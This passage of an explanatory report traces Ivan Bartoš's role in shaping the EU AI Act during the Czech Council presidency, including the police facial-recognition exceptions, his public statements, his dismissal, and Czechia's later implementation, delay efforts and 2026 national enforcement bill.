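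By December, AlgorithmWatch thought that the draft "rather enables the use of RBI [remote biometric identification] instead of prohibiting it". Legally, the text did not permit any use by itself, because the police also needed a national law and an authorisation for each use. But its list of permitted purposes gave governments a model for such a law.

A later Czech plan showed that the critics had good reason to worry about national laws. *Biometric surveillance in the Czech Republic*, Trojánek's article for the digital rights group Iuridicum Remedium, describes a government-approved plan to legalise facial recognition at international airports, where a system had been running since 2018. The plan would have let courts authorise searches for whole "predefined categories of persons", which would defeat the purpose of individual authorisation.

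### The Pirates and Bartoš

Bartoš's own party, the Czech Pirate Party, opposed what the text allowed. The party and its MEP Marcel Kolaja supported Reclaim Your Face, a European campaign against biometric mass surveillance. When the Commission presented its proposal, *Pirates*, a statement on the website of the German Pirate MEP Patrick Breyer, called the procedural safeguards for facial recognition "a mere smokescreen". The Council's text kept most of those safeguards and widened the exceptions.

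In June 2023 the Parliament voted to ban live facial surveillance in public spaces, a vote celebrated in the European Pirate Party's *Historic vote* (2023). The final deal restored the police exceptions. In the party's *Pirates don’t support flawed AI Act* (2024), Kolaja said that national governments had "managed to cripple the AI Act" and complained that it had gone wrong at the last minute. The governments had agreed on their exceptions more than a year earlier, at a meeting chaired by Bartoš, the leader of Kolaja's national party, though the change may have looked last-minute from the Parliament's side.

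Before the final vote in the Parliament, Patrick Breyer announced that the Pirate MEPs would vote against the act, which he called "an instruction manual" for biometric mass surveillance. He argued that over 6,000 people were subject to European arrest warrants for the listed offences, so governments could always find a reason to watch any public space. He underestimates the limits on time and place that each authorisation must contain, although a court that approves one request after another could come close to what he describes.

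Bartoš does not seem to have published a reply to the rights groups' letter or explained how the Council's text fitted his party's position. After the Parliament approved the act, the Czech government article *Europoslanci schválili nová pravidla pro umělou inteligenci*, published by Digitální Česko, quoted him on the opportunities and risks of new technologies and on Czechia's part in winning unanimous support. The quotation does not mention facial recognition. He has opposed mass surveillance elsewhere, asking in *Letter to Brunner*, as a member of parliament, for EU rules that would not allow "indiscriminate scanning of private communications".

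## What has Bartoš said about regulating AI, and what did he do at home?

Bartoš's best-known statements on AI are short, and most were released by press offices. He spoke most freely in June 2022, before the presidency began. At home he was responsible for digitising the state, while the industry ministry led on AI strategy. He lost his post in September 2024 over a failed system for building permits.

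### Statements before and during the presidency

In June 2022, Bartoš spoke to Luca Bertuzzi for a Euractiv podcast during a meeting of telecoms ministers in Luxembourg. "We don't even have a definition of artificial intelligence," he said, as quoted in Biometric Update's *Will Czech Republic reach its AI, digital identity goals during its EU* (2022). He distinguished AI from ordinary algorithms, such as those that affect how people deal with government services. The presidency later drew a similar line between AI and software that only executes rules written by people.

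He also compared the AI Act with the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, the EU's two recent laws on online platforms. He said lawmakers working on those laws had been "looking backward to what already happened" on the internet, but with AI it was "five to twelve", a Czech idiom for the last moment, because the technology was changing fast. He wanted a legal framework that would say "this is ok" and help people, although the AI Act bans some practices and restricts many others.

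Reports of the interview differ on which two laws Bartoš meant when he said he wanted a general approach "during our presidency on both". Biometric Update named the AI Act and the European digital identity, while IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, named the AI Act and the Data Act. IAPP is probably right, because Euractiv's own description of the episode mentions the Data Act and not digital identity. If so, he achieved only one of the two goals, since the Data Act got no further than a progress report.

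That summer CEPA quoted him as wanting the AI Act to remain "business and innovation-friendly" and connected this to Czechia's dependence on exports. It did not say where he had used the phrase. The exemptions he reportedly wanted, such as the one for insurance pricing, suggest that he meant it. The presidency's drafts are weaker evidence of his views, since Biometric Update reported a suggestion that the uses deleted from the high-risk list in July, such as biometric categorisation, could serve as concessions in negotiations with the Parliament.

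On 13 July Bartoš presented the presidency's digital plans to the European Parliament's industry committee. Mangin reports in *AI, digital ID wallet and cybersecurity of institutions* that the main subject was protecting the EU's own institutions against cyberattacks, which Bartoš called "urgent". On AI, he said only that the governments should have a common position by the end of the year. He was speaking for the presidency, so we can learn little about his own opinions from the hearing.

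When ministers from the 27 governments adopted the compromise on 6 December, Bartoš issued two similar statements supporting it as chair of the meeting. In the press release, *Council of EU* (2022), he said they had achieved "a delicate balance which will boost innovation and uptake" of AI across Europe, with "full respect of the fundamental rights of our citizens". In the version Euractiv quoted, he added that the text took account of the governments' main concerns.

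### Statements on the finished law

The Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March 2024, and Bartoš's office published a press release the next day. In it, he credited the presidency with the governments' unanimous support and said that Czechia had played an important role in the later negotiations with the Parliament. Czechia no longer chaired the Council during those negotiations, so it could only have played that role as one government among 27.

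In the release, which Digitální Česko published, Bartoš's office wrote that the act would ban the use of AI to predict crimes. The actual ban is much narrower, and Czechia had argued against a complete ban four months earlier.

He made a longer statement, also through his office, on 1 August 2024, when the act entered into force. The Czech news agency CTK distributed it. He wanted to ensure the "ethical and transparent use" of AI, protect citizens' rights and help Czech businesses become leaders in the field. He said the EU was "setting a global standard". The presidency had expressed the same ambition two years earlier, writing in its priorities that the EU could be a "first mover" in making rules for AI.

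According to CTK, Bartoš also said the act was not regulation in the traditional sense, because it focused on protecting people from misuse and from high-risk systems. He was presumably trying to reassure businesses, but the act is legally an ordinary EU regulation, with detailed duties and large fines. He also promised that citizens would be "assured that artificial intelligence works in their favor", which no law of this kind can guarantee.

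In these statements, Bartoš does not discuss ChatGPT, general-purpose AI, the effect of AI on jobs or the risk of a catastrophe, though he may have done so in Czech interviews or in parliament. The statements show only that he did not treat these subjects as central to the case for the act, even in 2024, when general-purpose AI had become one of the most disputed parts of the law.

### What Bartoš put in the balance

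Bartoš spoke of balancing innovation, the uptake of AI and the success of European companies against the fundamental rights of citizens. He left out the police and the security services, so a reader of his statements would think that the governments had weighed rights only against economic growth. Yet the Council's text restricted rights most clearly for the benefit of the police and the security services. It excluded national security from the act and lengthened the list of reasons for using live facial recognition, and neither change helps a start-up sell its software.

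His wording also makes it hard to see what anyone gave up. If citizens' rights enjoy "full respect", citizens gave up nothing and there was little to balance. The rights groups that had written to him in October thought the text weakened those rights considerably. His description of the balance also leaves out small companies that build products on other firms' models, whose complaint was about who should bear the cost of compliance.

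He does not say in any of these statements which side should yield when the two conflict. He was much clearer about a law against online child abuse that the Commission proposed in the spring of 2022, which could oblige companies to search private messages. POLITICO quoted Bartoš as calling this obligation "completely inadmissible". He chose privacy even though fighting child abuse is about as strong a public interest as there is.

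His role explains much of the difference. A presidency that publicly takes sides loses the trust of the governments it has to bring together, so he had good reason to be vague in December 2022. That reason no longer applied in 2024, when he was speaking as a Czech minister about a finished law. But his coalition government had supported the police exceptions, so criticising them would have meant criticising his colleagues and the text he had himself put to the ministers.

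Bartoš's emphasis seems to have moved between 2022 and 2024, from a business-friendly law to one that protects citizens. This may reflect the occasion more than a change of mind. In the summer of 2022 many governments were worried about overregulation, while the 2024 releases explained a new law to the public.

### His portfolio at home

As Deputy Prime Minister for Digitalisation, Bartoš coordinated the digitisation of public services across the ministries. His European digital agenda unit handled the negotiations on EU digital laws, including the AI Act. The industry ministry was responsible for economic policy on AI, such as support for companies and the national strategy.

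The government adopted that strategy, Úřad vlády ČR's *Národní strategie umělé inteligence ČR 2030*, in July 2024. It contains forewords by the prime minister and the industry minister, and sets goals for education, AI skills and adapting to changes in the labour market. It is unclear how much Bartoš contributed. The strategy was mainly the industry ministry's project, and having "digitalisation" in his ministerial title is not enough reason to count it among his achievements.

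The Digital and Information Agency was more clearly his work. It started in January 2023 and took over the interior ministry's central e-government systems, such as the registers that offices use to share data about citizens. A year later it launched eDoklady, an app that lets people show their identity card on their phone. The idea resembles the European wallet on which the Czech presidency had won agreement in 2022.

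He also tried to bring more women into the IT sector. At the opening of the second Week for Digital Czechia, an annual series of events, he said women made up only about 10% of IT workers in Czechia, compared with about 20% in the EU, CNN Prima News reported. He had signed a European commitment to reduce the gap.

The results for public services were mixed. The "Digital Constitution" requires offices to offer their services online. As of March 2025, six months after he left, offices had published descriptions of 84% of their services, but online forms for only 17% of the services suitable for digitisation, according to the minutes of a government advisory body, Rada vlády pro informační společnost's *Předsednictvo RVIS zápis* (2025). The numbers had begun to rise in the last quarter of 2024, just after his departure, though some of that work must have started while he was in office.

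The slow progress also limited what the state could do with AI. Křepelka (2025) found in *Artificial Intelligence in the Czech Government* that until recently the government had used AI only for chatbots and internal analyses. More advanced uses need well-organised digital records, and he described Czech digitisation as "perfunctory".

### The building permits and his dismissal

As Minister of Regional Development, Bartoš was also responsible for building law. A new building act required offices to process permits digitally from 1 July 2024. Applicants would upload their plans to a portal, and the authorities involved would share one electronic file instead of sending each other paper.

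The ministry launched the system on time, but it did not work properly. Officials complained of outages and missing functions, and in many places they handled applications more slowly than before. Architects and mayors joined the criticism over the summer. On 24 September Prime Minister Petr Fiala announced that he would have Bartoš dismissed for failing to manage the project.

Bartoš replied that he had inherited a law with an ambitious deadline and very little preparation from the previous government, and that disputes over public contracts had then delayed his ministry by months. He thought the faults could be repaired and that his dismissal was political. The timing gave the second claim some support, because the Pirates had lost nearly all their seats in regional elections a few days earlier and were at their weakest. The party left the government soon afterwards.

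His defence is only partly convincing. Andrej Babiš's government did pass the building act in 2021. But Bartoš had been minister for two and a half years when the system went live, and parliament had already postponed most of the act by a year. When it became obvious that the software was unfinished, he could have asked for more time, but he chose to keep the date.

The failure was unrelated to AI, but because of it Czechia lost the minister responsible for the AI Act two months after the act entered into force. Labour minister Marian Jurečka took over digitalisation. Czechia still had no law on who would enforce the act.

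### The industry ministry takes over

Eight months later, on 28 May 2025, the government approved a plan for applying the act, according to ÚNMZ's *Vláda schválila klíčový dokument pro rozvoj i bezpečnost AI v Česku* (2025). The government made the industry ministry the coordinator and asked it to write a national law. The AI Act applies directly in every member state, so this law only has to settle matters that the EU left to each country, above all who supervises companies and how they are punished.

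The plan divided the work among existing offices. The Czech Telecommunication Office (ČTÚ) would check whether companies comply. ÚNMZ, the standards and metrology office, would approve the independent bodies that certify high-risk systems. The Czech Standardization Agency would run a regulatory sandbox, a controlled environment where companies can test new AI products under an authority's supervision.

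The government wanted to add as little as possible to the EU rules. ČTÚ's leaflet *AI Act v ČR* calls the national law minimalist and promises "no gold plating", the term for national requirements on top of EU rules. Fiala's party, ODS, now in opposition, agrees. Its shadow cabinet's *Usnesení stínové vlády č. 6* demands that Czechia apply the act in a minimal form and says the country should use AI, not primarily regulate it. The change of government after the 2025 election therefore made little difference to the approach.

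### The push for delay

Czechia also wanted to postpone parts of the act itself. Jan Kavalírek, then the government's commissioner for AI, submitted a proposal to the Council on 6 June 2025, according to Sedlák's *Česko v Bruselu vyjednalo odklad kritizované regulace umělé inteligence*. The Czechs argued that companies could not comply with rules that still lacked guidance and infrastructure. Three years earlier, Bartoš had thought lawmakers had hardly any time left.

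At first they had little success. In August 2025 a Czech briefing, I-STAR's *Evropský akt o umělé inteligenci a Česká republika*, reported that the other governments had rejected a two-year delay. But on 19 November the Commission proposed one itself, in a package of amendments called the digital omnibus. The Parliament approved the final version on 16 June 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk rules would have begun to apply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) lists the amending law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

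The rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI used as a safety component in regulated products follow on 2 August 2028. The Commission had wanted to tie the start to the availability of technical standards, but governments and the Parliament preferred fixed dates, as epravo.cz's *AI omnibus* (2026) explains. Fixed dates give companies more certainty, but the standards may be late again.

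Besides postponing parts of the act, the omnibus eased some of its requirements. Companies now have to support their employees' knowledge of AI but need not guarantee a particular level of it, and more medium-sized firms benefit from simplified paperwork. Countries have until August 2027 to open their sandboxes, a year longer than before. The omnibus also made the act stricter in one area by banning AI systems meant to create child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such content if their providers have not taken adequate precautions.

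Kavalírek claims much of the credit for the delay. He told Sedlák that all of Europe had gained time "thanks to our initiative", and Sedlák also describes the delay as largely Czech work. Czechia did raise the idea five months before the Commission proposed it. But the technical standards were late for everyone, so the Commission and the other governments had their own reason to postpone the rules. Kavalírek also has a stake in this account, because he now represents Central and Eastern European organisations on AI policy in Brussels.

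### The national law in late 2026

Babiš returned to power after the election, and his government inherited the unfinished bill for the national law, which it approved on 9 November 2026. Brejlová reported in *Česko má Radu pro umělou inteligenci, členy jsou Pěchouček nebo Rehák* that the bill still had to go to the Chamber of Deputies. According to Hospodářské noviny's *Je to velké téma, říká o AI Babiš a založí Radu vlády* (2026), the government created an AI council of researchers and entrepreneurs under the prime minister on the same day, on the initiative of the computer scientist Vladimír Mařík.

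Under the bill, ČTÚ remains the main supervisor. The Czech National Bank supervises banks and insurers, and the data protection office covers some other areas. The choice of ČTÚ is slightly surprising. According to I-STAR, Karel Havlíček, the industry minister who put forward the bill, doubted that ČTÚ had the capacity for the job when he was in opposition and suggested giving it to the ministry.

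His doubts were reasonable. ČTÚ needs at least 24 posts for its new task, and the law will cost more than 207 million crowns (over €8 million) from 2026 to 2028, according to Domácí Politika's *Dozor nad AI dostane ČTÚ. Unijní termín Česko minulo před rokem* (2026). Sedlák reported in *ČTÚ rozjíždí dohled nad umělou inteligencí, nové oddělení zahájilo provoz* that the office opened its AI department on 1 September with a head and three specialists. The department can use its supervisory powers only once the law has passed.

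Two other authorities objected to the bill before the government approved it. The data protection office questioned its role and expected to get too little money for it. The national cybersecurity agency wanted to give opinions only on matters within its own field.

Czechia is late in designating its supervisors, which the EU required member states to do by 2 August 2025. I-STAR counted the government's plan of May 2025 as meeting the deadline, but the plan did not give any office the power to impose fines. The ministry warned that the Commission could take action against Czechia, and proposed that the law take effect 15 days after publication. The omnibus made the delay less harmful, because the high-risk rules do not apply yet. But the bans already apply, so Czech citizens have some rights under the act that no Czech authority can fully enforce.

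Under the bill, the authority can first ask a company that breaks a rule to fix the problem, and if it does, no penalty proceedings follow, as the industry ministry explained on its social media account, Průmysl a obchod ČR (2026). This leniency makes sense for a small firm with incomplete documentation, but it is less satisfactory when the damage has already happened, for example when faulty software has rejected hundreds of job applicants. For public bodies, the bill limits fines to 10 million crowns.

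On 1 December 2026 the ministry's AI committee was still discussing how to apply the act and the omnibus, and the sandbox was still in preparation, according to Průmysl a obchod ČR (2026).
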